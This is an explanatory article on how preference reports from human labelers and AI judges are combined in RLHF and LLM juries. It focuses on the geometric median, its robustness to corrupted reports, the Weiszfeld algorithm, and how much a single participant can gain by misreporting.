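# Combining human and AI preferences with the geometric median and other aggregation rules, and the incentive to misreport

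## What is reported, how it is combined and what counts as manipulation

Developers of AI systems draw on judgments from many sources when they decide how a system should behave. Paid workers compare a chatbot's answers, language models score other models' outputs, and on some open platforms anyone can rate content. These sources disagree, but the system usually has to behave the same way for everyone, so someone must choose an aggregation rule, a function that combines the reported judgments into one result. The most familiar rule is the average. Another is the geometric median, the point with the smallest sum of straight-line distances to the reports.

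The choice of rule affects whose views count and whether participants report honestly, since someone who understands the rule may see that a false report would serve them better than a true one. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, have studied this problem in elections since long before language models existed. Engineers have worked on the related problem of how far a few broken or malicious inputs can shift a result. The two problems are easy to confuse, but a rule that handles one well can handle the other badly.

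### From comparisons to a trained model

Human judgments usually shape a model's behavior through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer starts with a language model already trained to predict text and shows a person, the labeler, a prompt with two of the model's answers. The labeler picks the better one. Coyne (2026) describes the next steps in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. The developer merges the judgments wherever several people judged the same output, then fits a reward model, a second model that scores any possible output. The developer then trains the language model further so that it is more likely to produce outputs that score well.

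A choice between two answers is not yet a score. The standard bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. If output $y$ has reward $r(x,y)$ on prompt $x$, the probability that a labeler prefers it to output $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

The labeler's choice probabilities depend only on the gap between the two rewards. The labeler picks the higher-reward output about 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and about 95% when it is 3, and is equally likely to pick either output when there is no gap. Training finds the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, express this as minimizing a sum to which each recorded choice of $y^+$ over $y^-$ adds $\log(1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))})$. This term is close to zero when the rewards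 strongly agree with the labeler, and it grows roughly linearly with the gap when they disagree.

The scores then become the target for the policy, the trained system's rule for choosing outputs. In the classical form the developer looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

where the KL term measures how far the new policy has drifted from the model it started as. A large $\beta$ makes drift cheap. Even a small difference in reward can then move a lot of probability from one answer to another, so, as Halpern and colleagues point out, an error in combining labels that looks minor in the reward model can become a large one in the finished system. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the policy straight from the comparisons. They still have to reconcile labelers who disagree.

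These formulas don't require a human labeler. With AI feedback, a language model reads the two outputs and picks the better one, and the rest of the training can stay the same. The best-known version is Constitutional AI. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe it as replacing many separate harmfulness labels with a short list of written principles, which a model uses to critique and revise outputs. They add that someone still has to choose the principles, which is again a social choice problem.

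Models now also do much of the evaluation because human evaluation, though still the gold standard, cannot keep up with the pace at which developers revise their models (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026, *RoPoLL*). Some evaluators have several language models, called an LLM jury, score the same output and then average the scores, so that the result does not depend on the quirks of a single judge.

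### What pooling leaves out

In ordinary RLHF, developers pool all labelers' comparisons into a single dataset and fit a single reward to it, without estimating what any one labeler wants. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this practice with recent calls to collect preferences person by person or group by group. Pooling treats labelers as interchangeable and their disagreements as noisy readings of one underlying truth. A geometric median cannot be computed here because there is no separate vector for each participant.

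Pooling comparisons is still an aggregation rule, even if nobody chose it as one. Given unlimited comparisons and a score that can be set independently for each output, the Bradley–Terry reward ranks outputs exactly as the Borda count does, an eighteenth-century voting rule that scores each option by how often voters prefer it to a randomly drawn rival. This rule favors answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate.

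Pooling also destroys information. A population split evenly between two answers, with strong feelings on both sides, produces the same 50–50 record as a population that does not care at all. Halpern and colleagues report that no method can tell the two populations apart if each person supplies only one comparison. Two comparisons per person can be enough, under mild conditions, if the developer records who made each one.

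### Three kinds of report vector

Rules that act on participants separately need each participant's preferences as a list of numbers, called a report vector. Research on these rules uses three quite different kinds of report vector, each with its own assumption about what the participant wants.

The vector being combined can hold reward parameters fitted to one person's choices. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) assume that every output is described by the same list of features and that each labeler has a personal vector of weights $\theta_i$. A labeler's reward for an output is the weighted sum of its features. Suppose the features are detail and caution, and a labeler's weights are (1, 0.5). An answer with feature values (3, 1) is worth 3.5 to this labeler, and one with values (1, 2) is worth 2. With a gap of 1.5, the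 labeler picks the first answer about 82% of the time. The developer can estimate the weights from enough such choices. The labeler reports only preferences between pairs of outputs, never the weights themselves, and misreports by answering as a person with different weights would.

Labelers in this model want a policy whose outputs score highly by their own weights, which is different from wanting the combined weights to be close to their own. With the two answers above, a policy that always picks the higher-scoring one will pick the labeler's favorite if the combined weights are (2, 1). If they are (0.3, 0.8), it will pick the other answer, even though these weights are closer to the labeler's own (1, 0.5). A guarantee about the distance between weights therefore doesn't automatically protect a labeler's interest in the policy.

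In an LLM jury, the vector is instead one judge's scores for one output on several attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness. Acharya and colleagues use four or five attributes on a bounded scale. They assume that each output has a true score on each attribute and ask how close the combined scores come to the true ones. Judges in their model can make large, systematic errors, but they do not misreport scores to get a result they prefer.

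Participants may instead state an ideal point. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) gives each voter a target vector $t$, such as a preferred value for every setting in a content-moderation system, and assumes that the voter wants the result to be as close to $t$ as possible in straight-line distance. It also covers voters who care more about some settings than others, by weighting distance more heavily along the dimensions that matter more to them.

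What counts as a true report also depends on why the developer asked for it. Coyne separates three roles for labelers. They may extend the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about facts or about what the community thinks, or hold some authority over the system as representatives of the public. Labelers who vote their own conscience have arguably misreported if they were standing in for the designers, but not if they were representing the public. The theory of manipulation fits representatives best, because the developer set out to collect their own preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues in effect adopt this reading when they assume that the labelers are representative of the population the system should serve.

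### When a false report pays

A rule is strategyproof if no participant can ever get a result they like better by misreporting. For participants with targets the condition is short. Write $F$ for the rule, $t$ for one participant's target, $s$ for any other report they might send, and $\theta$ for everybody else's reports. Then $F$ is strategyproof if

$$\|F(t,\theta) - t\| \le \|F(s,\theta) - t\| \quad \text{for all } t, s \text{ and } \theta$$

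When a labeler cares about the policy, the policy's expected value to that labeler replaces distance, and honest answers must give at least as much expected value as any other answers. In both cases, honesty must be the best choice whatever the others report, so a participant has no reason to guess at their reports or spy on them.

The mean fails this test badly because a single participant can move it to any target. Suppose four participants report (0, 0) and a fifth wants (1, 0). If the fifth is honest, the mean is (0.2, 0), at a distance of 0.8 from the target. If the fifth reports (5, 0) instead, the mean is exactly (1, 0). Whatever the others report, a participant can find the report they need by multiplying their target by the number of participants and subtracting the sum of the others' reports. If two participants with different targets both do this, their reports never settle. Suppose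 one of the four now wants (−1, 0), and the two keep responding to each other. In each round, each has to exaggerate by a further 10 to cancel the other's last move, and they never reach a point where both are content to stop.

A rule is either strategyproof or not, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues also measure how far a rule falls short. They define strategic gain as the distance between a participant's target and the result after an honest report, divided by the same distance after the best false report. A rule is alpha-strategyproof if this gain never exceeds 1 + alpha. The mean is not alpha-strategyproof for any finite alpha, because the best false report reduces the distance to zero. They argue that a participant may not bother to lie for a small gain, since working out a good lie takes information and computation and risks exposure. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead limit the difference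 between the value a labeler can obtain by lying and by reporting honestly.

Strategyproofness alone is also easy to achieve, since a rule that ignores every report and always returns (0, 0) is strategyproof. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore pair it with unanimity, which requires that when all participants want the same outcome, the rule returns it.

### Faults, attacks and self-interest

A bad report can come from a fault, an attack or self-interest. When a judge model returns badly formatted text, the software that reads its scores may record a zero on every attribute. Acharya and colleagues found that the smallest of their 13 judges failed in this way on 33% of the multilingual prompts in one benchmark, though the average across judges was 3.4% on that benchmark and 0.6% on another. An attacker floods the data with flipped preferences to make the result wrong, and may not care what the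 wrong result is. A self-interested participant has a result they want, like anyone else, and distorts their report only as far as that helps them get it.

Engineers usually measure protection against faults and attacks by the breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted reports that can push a result arbitrarily far. A rule with a high breakdown point can still reward misreporting. Suppose five people score an answer out of 10, and the developer publishes the average. No single report can move the average by more than 2 points, so nobody can push it arbitrarily far. But if four people give a 5 and the fifth thinks the answer deserves a 7, an honest report produces an average of 5.4, while a false 10 raises it to 6. The false report brings the average closer to the score the fifth person wants, and a 10 is unlikely to look suspicious on a ten-point scale.

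A rule can also remove any incentive to lie without being robust to corrupted reports. One example is a rule that always adopts the report of one fixed participant. Nobody can gain by lying, because that participant gets exactly what they ask for and the other reports are ignored. But if that participant's report is corrupted, the result can be anything.

Guarantees against hostile reports usually assume an honest majority. El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider it more realistic that every user wants to pull the algorithm toward their own target, in which case there may be no honest majority. The geometric median is their main example of this mismatch, because a colluding minority cannot take control of it but a single voter can sometimes gain by misreporting.

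### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In general, an ordinary voting rule cannot be fair, responsive and strategyproof all at once. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved an old conjecture, that every voting system invites strategic voting, for "all significant systems of voting in which chance plays no role". Mark Satterthwaite reached the same result independently in 1975. According to the handbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, the result applies when the rule always names a single winner, there are at least three alternatives, and voters may hold any preferences. If each alternative can win under some set of votes, then either one fixed voter always gets their favorite or some voter will sometimes do better by misreporting.

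Under the Borda count, which pooled RLHF implicitly uses, a single labeler can change the winner by misreporting. Suppose three labelers compare four outputs in all pairs. One ranks them a, b, c, d, and the other two rank them c, b, d, a. Output c gets 7 pairwise wins and b gets 6, so c wins. The first labeler prefers b to c. By reporting the ranking b, a, d, c instead, this labeler raises b to 7 wins and lowers c to 6, so b wins. An and Du stress that the theorem also applies to rules learned from data, so training a rule can at most make successful manipulation rarer.

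A designer can avoid the theorem's conditions by using chance, limiting questions to two possible answers, or paying participants. The usual way around the theorem is to assume that people have only certain kinds of preferences. Suppose the outcome is a point on a line and everyone prefers results nearer to their own target. Then the ordinary median of an odd number of reports is strategyproof. A person whose target lies above the median can't change it by reporting a higher value, and reporting a value below it can only move the result further from their target. The assumption that participants want a result near their ideal point extends this restriction to many dimensions. It guarantees less there, since the geometric median is still not strategyproof.

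### Labels with no preference behind them

All of these definitions compare a report with the participant's true preference, so they assume that one exists. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that labelers often have none. They draw on sixty years of survey research to distinguish genuine preferences from answers people give without holding any opinion, preferences people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, and measurement artifacts, such as those caused by misreading the task.

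Two ratings by the same person of very similar prompts or exchanges count as inconsistent here if they lie 15 or more points apart on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, 136 of 683 pairs (about 20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, 240 of 673 were (about 36%). One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a request for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor's controls a harm rating of 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

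The prompts in each PluriHarms pair were similar but not identical, and in four of the seven pairs they differed enough in meaning that one should have been rated more harmful, so part of that 36% may reflect sound judgment. For three pairs with equivalent meaning, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points, which is harder to attribute to sound judgment. Both datasets also record ratings, whereas most RLHF data consists of choices between two outputs, which is an easier task. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many such choices rest on stable preferences, especially where one answer is clearly better, but they worry about contested questions of value. They argue that carelessness alone doesn't explain the inconsistency, because it persists among labelers who passed attention checks.

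A labeler can give a false report without lying. If a labeler has no settled target, no particular report is the honest one, and the gain from misreporting is undefined. Under the Bradley–Terry model, even a labeler with firm preferences sometimes chooses the output they value less; the labeler with weights (1, 0.5) does so 18% of the time. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore define a misreport as answering throughout from a different set of weights, so that no single odd label counts as strategic. Their definition still requires the labeler to have a true set of weights.

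Labelers who answer inconsistently can also change a result without meaning to. In PluriHarms, less consistent labelers gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than more consistent ones, and removing the least consistent flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a reward model trained on the filtered labels would be better.

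## How the geometric median combines reports

How far one careless, broken or dishonest report can move the result depends on how the rule treats distance. Under the geometric median, every report pulls on the result equally hard, however far away it is, whereas under the mean a report twice as far away pulls twice as hard.

For report vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the geometric median is the point $g$ with the smallest sum of straight-line distances to them:

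$$g = \arg\min_{z} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|z - x_i\|$$

Vardi and Zhang (2000), in *The multivariate L1-median and associated data depth*, describe the geometric median as the warehouse site with the lowest total travel cost when each customer needs one trip a day and the cost of a trip is proportional to its length. The mean would be the best site if costs grew with the square of the distance, in which case one remote customer could dominate the decision.

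### Every report pulls with a force of one

Suppose the current guess is $z$, and someone moves it a small step. A step straight toward a report shortens the distance to that report by the full length of the step. A step at right angles leaves that distance almost unchanged. Each report therefore acts on $z$ like an arrow of length one pointing from $z$ to the report. At the minimum no step reduces the total, so the arrows must cancel:

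$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{x_i - g}{\|x_i - g\|} = 0$$

The geometric median gives every report an equal pull, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues treat as a fairness principle, "one voter, one vote with a unit force". This can be modelled with a table that has a hole at the position of each report. One string runs through each hole, the strings are tied in a single knot on top of the table, and equal weights hang from the ends below. Without friction, the knot comes to rest at the geometric median, because each weight pulls equally hard however far its hole is from the knot. With springs in place of the weights, each pulling in proportion to its length, the knot would move to the mean.

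The equation changes when the result lies exactly on someone's report, because that report has no direction in which to pull. It can instead hold the result in place against a combined pull of up to one, so a report is the geometric median whenever the arrows from all the others add up to a length of at most one. This happens often in small panels. Suppose two AI judges score an answer (4, 4) and (3, 4), and a third fails and returns (0, 0). Seen from (3, 4), the other two pull in directions (1, 0) and (−0.6, −0.8). Their sum, (0.4, −0.8), has length 0.89, so the geometric median is exactly (3, 4), while the mean is (2.33, 2.67).

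By the same test, if at least half of the participants report the same point, that point is the result whatever the others report, because their combined pull is too weak to move it.

The geometric median is always unique when the reports do not all lie on one straight line. The distance to a report grows at a constant rate as one moves directly away from it, but curves upward along any line that misses it. If the reports are not all on one line, every line misses at least one of them, so the total distance curves upward along every line and has only one lowest point. When they do all lie on one line, the rule reduces to the ordinary median. With an even number of reports, any point between the middle two then minimizes the total distance, and the designer needs a convention for choosing one.

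### One outlier among five reports

If five participants report (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (100, 100), the mean is (20.4, 20.4), which is far from four of the five reports. The geometric median is about (0.79, 0.79).

The reports are symmetric about the diagonal, so the result must be a point $(t, t)$ on it. Suppose $t$ lies between 0.5 and 1. The reports at (1, 1) and (100, 100) both pull up the diagonal with force one, and (0, 0) pulls down it with force one, which leaves a net upward force of one. The reports at (1, 0) and (0, 1) must cancel that force. Their sideways pulls cancel each other, and their combined pull down the diagonal is

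$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,(2t - 1)}{\sqrt{2t^2 - 2t + 1}}$$

Setting this equal to one and squaring both sides gives $2(2t-1)^2 = 2t^2 - 2t + 1$, which simplifies to

$$6t^2 - 6t + 1 = 0$$

The roots are about 0.21 and 0.79. Only the larger one works, because the two corner reports pull the point down the diagonal only when $t$ is above 0.5.

If the outlier moves from (100, 100) to (1000, 1000), the mean rises to 200.4 in each coordinate. The geometric median stays where it was, since the outlier still pulls in the same direction with the same force. It would also stay there if the outlier moved to (1, 1), so a participant who reports (100, 100) has the same effect on the geometric median as one who reports (1, 1).

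Without the fifth report, the result would be (0.5, 0.5), the center of the square. The fifth participant moves it by 0.41, more than a quarter of the square's diagonal, and would move it just as far with a sincere report of (1, 1). The rule gives each outlier a single vote rather than detecting and discarding it.

### The Weiszfeld iteration

No general formula gives the geometric median in two or more dimensions, so software approximates it. The standard method comes from a 1937 paper by Endre Weiszfeld, a Hungarian who was then 16. Beck and Sabach (2014), in *Weiszfeld's Method*, trace its history and derive it from the balance of forces. Solving the balance equation for $g$, as if the distances were already known, gives

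$$g = \frac{\sum_i x_i / \|g - x_i\|}{\sum_i 1 / \|g - x_i\|}$$

This doesn't settle the matter, because $g$ appears on both sides. But it offers a way to improve a guess:

1. Start somewhere, usually at the mean.
2. Measure the distance from the current estimate to each report.
3. Give each report a weight of one divided by its distance.
4. Move the estimate to the weighted average of the reports.
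5. Repeat until the estimate moves by less than a chosen tolerance.

In the five-report example, the first estimate is (20.4, 20.4). The outlier is much farther from this point than the other reports are, so it gets only 6% of the total weight, and the next estimate is (6.36, 6.36). The following two are (2.05, 2.05) and (0.97, 0.97). Progress then slows because the estimate is so close to the report at (1, 1) that this report gets 88% of the weight. The estimate settles at (0.79, 0.79) after about 20 steps in total.

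Every step reduces the sum of distances unless the estimate is already the geometric median. Beck and Sabach prove this by showing that each step solves an easier problem, minimizing a weighted sum of squared distances with the current weights fixed. Any point with a smaller weighted sum than the current estimate also has a smaller sum of distances. Each step moves the estimate in the direction of the net pull, by the size of that pull divided by the sum of the weights. Near a report, that report's weight is very large, so the steps are short.

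If an estimate lands exactly on a report, the method divides by zero. The mathematician Harold Kuhn gave an example in 1973 with six reports at (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their geometric median is (0, 0), but if the method starts at about (1.62, 0), its next estimate is (1, 0), and it gets stuck there. This is very rare in practice.

Vardi and Zhang found an exact fix for the case where the estimate lands on a report. The pulls of all the other reports are added up, and the length of the sum is $r$. If $r$ is at most one, this report is the geometric median. Otherwise, the estimate moves a fraction $1 - 1/r$ of the way toward the weighted average of the other reports. In the five-report example, if the estimate landed on (1, 1), $r$ would be $\sqrt{2}$. The weighted average of the other four reports is about (0.63, 0.63), so the estimate would move 29% of the way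 there, to (0.89, 0.89). With this change, the method converges from any starting point.

Many implementations use cruder fixes. *Geometric Median Matching for Robust k-Subset Selection from Noisy Data* (2025), which uses the rule to pick training examples from a noisy collection, suggests leaving the report at zero distance from the estimate out of the sum or adding a small constant to the distances. Acharya and colleagues treat every distance below a small floor as equal to the floor. Leaving the report out moves the estimate away from it even when that report is the right answer. With a floor, the report gets a huge weight and the estimate barely moves, so the software may stop at the wrong point if the floor is far below the stopping tolerance.

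Beck and Sabach choose a starting point that keeps the iteration from landing on a report. They take the report with the smallest sum of distances to the others and test whether it is the geometric median. If it isn't, they make one repair step away from it. The new estimate has a smaller sum of distances than any report, and since the iteration never increases that sum, it can't reach one.

The computation is fast. Each step calculates $n$ distances across $d$ coordinates, so the work per step grows in proportion to $n \times d$. Acharya and colleagues put the total at microseconds for a jury of up to 20 judges and five attributes, compared with the seconds each judge model takes to produce its scores.

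It is harder to guarantee how many steps the method needs. Acharya and colleagues credit Vardi and Zhang with a proof that the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step. But Vardi and Zhang's 2000 paper proves only that the method converges, and reports that it did so quickly in simulations. *Distributed Statistical Estimation and Rates of Convergence in Normal Approximation* (2017) also describes the method's convergence rates as empirical. Beck and Sabach prove a slower rate. With their starting point, the sum of distances after $k$ steps exceeds the minimum by at most a constant divided by $k$.

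### How far a minority can move the result

The geometric median has a breakdown point of one half, which means that a hostile group making up less than half of the participants cannot drag the result arbitrarily far from the other reports. If the result were very far away, the honest reports would all lie in nearly the same direction from it, so their combined pull would be close to their number. The attackers' combined pull cannot exceed their own number, so the result stays within a limited distance as long as the honest participants outnumber them. Once the attackers make up half of the participants, they can all report the same remote point and take the result there.

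With the geometric median, a panel of three can withstand one corrupted report and a panel of five can withstand two. A panel of four can withstand only one, so adding a fourth judge to a panel of three doesn't protect it against more corrupted reports. According to Acharya and colleagues, no rule can have a higher breakdown point than the geometric median if shifting every report by the same amount also shifts the rule's result by that amount.

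"Not arbitrarily far" could still be very far. Minsker (2013), in *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces*, supplies the missing distance. Pick any point $z$ and suppose that all but a share $a$ of the reports lie within a distance $r$ of it, with $a$ below one half. Then the geometric median lies within $C_a r$ of $z$, where

$$C_a = \frac{1 - a}{\sqrt{1 - 2a}}$$

The constant is 1.006 for $a = 0.1$, 1.107 for $a = 0.3$ and 1.739 for $a = 0.45$. So if 30% of the reports are arbitrary and the other 70% lie within one unit of $z$, the geometric median is at most 1.107 units from $z$. The constant stays small until the share of arbitrary reports nears one half, where it grows without limit.

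The proof again uses a balance of forces. Suppose the result were farther from $z$ than $C_a r$. Seen from the result, the ball of radius $r$ around $z$ would fit inside a cone so narrow that every report in the ball would pull toward $z$ with a force of more than $a/(1-a)$. The ball contains at least $(1-a)n$ reports, so their combined pull toward $z$ would be more than $an$. The remaining reports number at most $an$ and can pull the other way with a total force of at most $an$, so the forces could not balance.

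In the five-report example, four of the reports lie within 0.71 of the center of the square. The constant for $a = 0.2$ is 1.03, so the geometric median must lie within 0.73 of the center, and it lies 0.41 away.

Minsker wanted the bound for combining independent estimates of a single true quantity, where it gives a strong guarantee. Suppose each of 20 independent estimates has a 10% chance of missing the truth by more than some margin. By his theorem, with $a$ set to 7/18, their geometric median has at most a 0.3% chance of missing the truth by more than 1.3 times that margin.

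The bound is less reassuring for preferences because it is a multiple of $r$, the spread of the honest reports, and collecting more reports doesn't shrink $r$ if people really disagree. When honest reports are far apart, a minority can move the result a long way without violating the bound. The bound also doesn't establish whether participants get a better result by reporting honestly.

### The result stays among the reports

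The Weiszfeld formula expresses the geometric median as a weighted average of the reports, with no negative weights. The median therefore lies in the convex hull of the reports, which is the set of all such averages. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the reports.

This matters when only some vectors make sense as a decision. If every participant divides a budget into shares that add up to one, every weighted average of their reports also adds up to one. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of three people who each want to spend everything on a different item and report (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The geometric median is an even split, whereas the coordinate-wise median, which takes the ordinary median of each coordinate separately, is (0, 0, 0) and spends nothing. If all reports satisfy the same linear limit, such as a cap on total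 spending, the geometric median does too. But the hull includes any false reports, so the geometric median can lie outside the hull of the honest ones.

### Choosing units is choosing who has power

Suppose five people are adjusting two settings of a content-moderation system, the deadline in hours for reviewing a post and the number of complaints that triggers a review. Each person reports the changes they want from the current values. Two want the deadline an hour shorter, two want it an hour longer, and all four want the number of complaints left alone. The fifth wants to keep the deadline but raise the number of complaints by 100. The reports are (−1, 0) twice, (1, 0) twice and (0, 100).

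The geometric median doesn't change the deadline and raises the number of complaints by 0.26. At a point $(0, y)$, each of the first four people pulls back toward zero with force $y/\sqrt{1+y^2}$, and together they balance the fifth person's pull of one unit when $y = 1/\sqrt{15} \approx 0.26$.

If we record the deadline in minutes instead, the first four reports become (−60, 0) and (60, 0), and the result raises the number of complaints by 15.5. Changing the units of one coordinate has changed the decision in the other, although nobody has changed their mind. The two camps are now so far apart that their pulls run mostly along the deadline axis, where they cancel, leaving little to resist the fifth person's pull on the number of complaints.

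Shifting all reports by the same amount, rotating them, or stretching every coordinate by the same factor changes the geometric median in the same way. Stretching only one coordinate does not always do so, which is why Vardi and Zhang call the rule "not affine equivariant". Acharya and colleagues list affine equivariance among its properties, but their proof covers only rotations and shifts.

A shared scoring scale reduces the problem but does not remove it. If a rubric contains two attributes that always receive the same score, the effect on distances is the same as keeping one of them and stretching its scale by $\sqrt{2}$. The units of reward parameters are often arbitrary. For example, if an output's length is measured in hundreds of words instead of words, its values become 100 times smaller, and a labeler's weight on length becomes 100 times larger to compensate. The labeler's choices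 between outputs stay the same, but the geometric median of several labelers' weights generally changes.

Designers can set the scales deliberately. Vardi and Zhang suggest deriving them from the spread of the reports, which makes the result independent of the original units but lets participants influence the scales through their reports. El-Mhamdi and colleagues study a "skewed" geometric median, which transforms the reports with a chosen matrix, takes their geometric median, and then transforms the result back. Skewing can weaken pulls along the dimensions that divide people most, where El-Mhamdi and colleagues find the strongest incentive to exaggerate.

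### From warehouses to faulty machines

The rule is much older than its uses in computing. In the early seventeenth century, Pierre de Fermat asked for the point with the smallest total distance to three given points, and Evangelista Torricelli showed how to construct it with ruler and compass. In 1909, the economist Alfred Weber added weights and more points to study where industries should locate. Weiszfeld's method went largely unnoticed until 1962, and others reinvented it in the meantime. Beck and Sabach retell Weiszfeld's story of how Kuhn, one of the reinventors, learned of the earlier work. After Kuhn lectured on the algorithm in Budapest, an audience member wrote "VAZSONYI", the name Weiszfeld had since adopted, on the blackboard.

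Statisticians adopted the geometric median, under names such as the spatial median and the L1-median, to find the center of data with gross errors. Computer scientists later applied it to training a shared model across many machines, where each machine sends a vector of proposed changes and some machines may be broken or hostile. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated PCA and Low Rank Column-wise Sensing* (2023) is one example. In this field, "Byzantine" describes machines that may send anything. Honest machines that work on similar data should send similar vectors, so a vector far from the rest is probably wrong. A person's preferences, however, can be far from everyone else's and still be reported accurately.

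## How much a participant gains by misreporting to a geometric median

The geometric median withstands a hostile minority, but a single participant can still gain by misreporting. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that this gain has no upper limit in the worst case. In a large group it does have a limit, which is close to zero when people disagree about equally in all directions and larger when they disagree mostly along one.

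### A lie that works among three participants

Suppose one participant reports (0, 0), a second reports a point extremely far to the right, and a third wants (0, 1). Three pulls of equal strength cancel only if they are 120 degrees apart. The second participant pulls straight to the right wherever the result is, so one of the other two must pull up and to the left and the other down and to the left, each at 60 degrees to the horizontal. The result must therefore lie on the line that rises to the right from (0, 0) at 60 degrees.

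If the third participant honestly reports (0, 1), the geometric median is about (0.289, 0.5), which is 0.577 from the target. If they report (0, 1.5), the median moves up the line to about (0.433, 0.75), which is 0.5 from the target. The strategic gain is 0.577 divided by 0.5, or 1.155. If the second report is at a large but finite distance, the gain differs very slightly.

No other report does better, because (0.433, 0.75) is the point on the line closest to (0, 1). The shortest path from a target to a line meets it at a right angle, but an honest pull must meet this line at 60 degrees, so it does not lead to the closest point. The gain is 1/cos(30°), where 30° is the difference between those two angles.

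The lie doesn't have to be an exaggeration. The third participant would get the same result by reporting (0.433, 0.75) itself, or any other point on the half-line that starts there and runs through (0, 1.5).

### The results one participant can reach

The same reasoning works for any group. A participant can move the median only to points where the combined pull of all the others has length at most one, and can reach any such point by reporting it. In the three-person case, these points fill a wedge between two lines from (0, 0), at 60 degrees above and below the horizontal.

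A participant whose target is inside the reachable set gets that target by reporting honestly. Misreporting can help only participants whose targets are outside the set, and the best outcome it can get them is the reachable point closest to their target.

With many other participants, the reachable set is small and close to an ellipsoid, a stretched or flattened ball. The others' pulls cancel at their own geometric median. Near that point, their combined pull grows in proportion to the distance from it, but faster in some directions than in others. The reachable set extends furthest in the directions where the pull grows most slowly.

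Suppose 100,000 people have reported, a quarter of them at each of the points (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). They are deeply divided on the first dimension and almost agree on the second. Their geometric median is (0, 0). Moving the result slightly to the right hardly changes the directions of their pulls, which are already nearly horizontal. Moving it up tilts every pull downward. One additional participant can therefore move the result about 0.01 to the left or right, but only about 0.0001 up or down. The points this participant can reach form an ellipse 100 times as long as it is high.

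If the reachable set were a ball, a participant would do best by reporting honestly. An honest report pulls the result from the center straight toward the participant's target, and that line meets the ball's surface at a right angle, so no other reachable point is closer to the target. When the set is a flattened ellipse, the line usually meets the boundary at a slant, and the participant can get closer to their target by misreporting to move the result along the boundary.

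### No limit in the worst case

El-Mhamdi and colleagues use this four-corner arrangement to prove their first theorem, that the geometric median is not alpha-strategyproof for any finite alpha. This holds even when the reports do not all lie on one line. They place equal numbers of participants at the four points (±X, ±1) and show that, once the group is large enough, some target gives a strategic gain of more than

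$$\frac{1 + X^2}{8X}$$

The gain can be arbitrarily large because X can be. The false report in the proof goes further inside the reachable set than necessary, which simplifies the proof but makes the gain smaller than it could be. In a very large group, the largest possible gain approaches $(1 + X^2)/(2X)$, which is 5.05 when X is 10.

To gain this much, a participant must have a target in a very particular place. In the example with 100,000 others, the honest result could be near the right-hand tip of the ellipse, with the target 0.00001 away in the direction (10, 1). The boundary there is almost horizontal, so the participant can slide the result along it to within about 0.000002 of the target. This cuts the distance to a fifth, but the honest result was already almost exactly what the participant wanted. The target in the proof is even closer to the honest result, at a distance of $n^{-3/2}$,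 where n is the number of other participants, or about 0.00000003 here. El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that strong incentives to lie are unlikely in practice, because the target must be placed so precisely.

In this example, the strategic gain for a participant whose target is one unit away is at most about 1.003, because their report can't move the result very far. As a group grows, the set of results one participant can reach shrinks toward a point, and the gain for any target at a fixed distance from the result falls toward 1.

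The strategic gain can be small even when a lie greatly increases a distant participant's influence. Suppose the target is one unit away in the direction (1, 10). An honest report moves the result about 0.0002 closer to the target than it would have been without this participant. The best false report moves it about 0.001 closer, which gives the participant the influence of five honest people. Yet the lie only reduces the distance to the target from 0.9998 to 0.9990. In a large group, the same limit of 1 + alpha applies to the reduction in distance for someone almost satisfied and to the increase in influence for someone far away.

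### Measuring resistance with the Hessian

The shape of the reachable set depends on how strongly the other participants' reports pull the result back toward the geometric median as it moves in each direction. The Hessian matrix, a table of the second derivatives of the average distance to the reports at the geometric median, gives the rate at which the average pull grows as the result moves away.

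A report adds nothing to the Hessian along the line between it and the result, because a small movement of the result along that line doesn't change the direction of the report's pull. At right angles to that line, the report resists movement in inverse proportion to its distance from the result. If most reports lie far out to the left and right, the result moves more easily left and right than in other directions.

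If H is the Hessian and g is the geometric median of the n other reports, the reachable set is approximately the set of points z with

$$\|H(z - g)\| \le \frac{1}{n}$$

An honest participant's pull, x, meets the boundary of this ellipsoid at a point where the perpendicular runs in the direction Hx. The larger the angle between x and Hx, the more the participant can gain. El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define the skewness of H as

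$$\text{skew}(H) = \max_{x \neq 0} \frac{\|x\| \, \|Hx\|}{x^{\top} H x} - 1$$

The fraction is one divided by the cosine of the angle between x and Hx. If the other participants resist equally in every direction, this angle is always zero, and so is the skewness.

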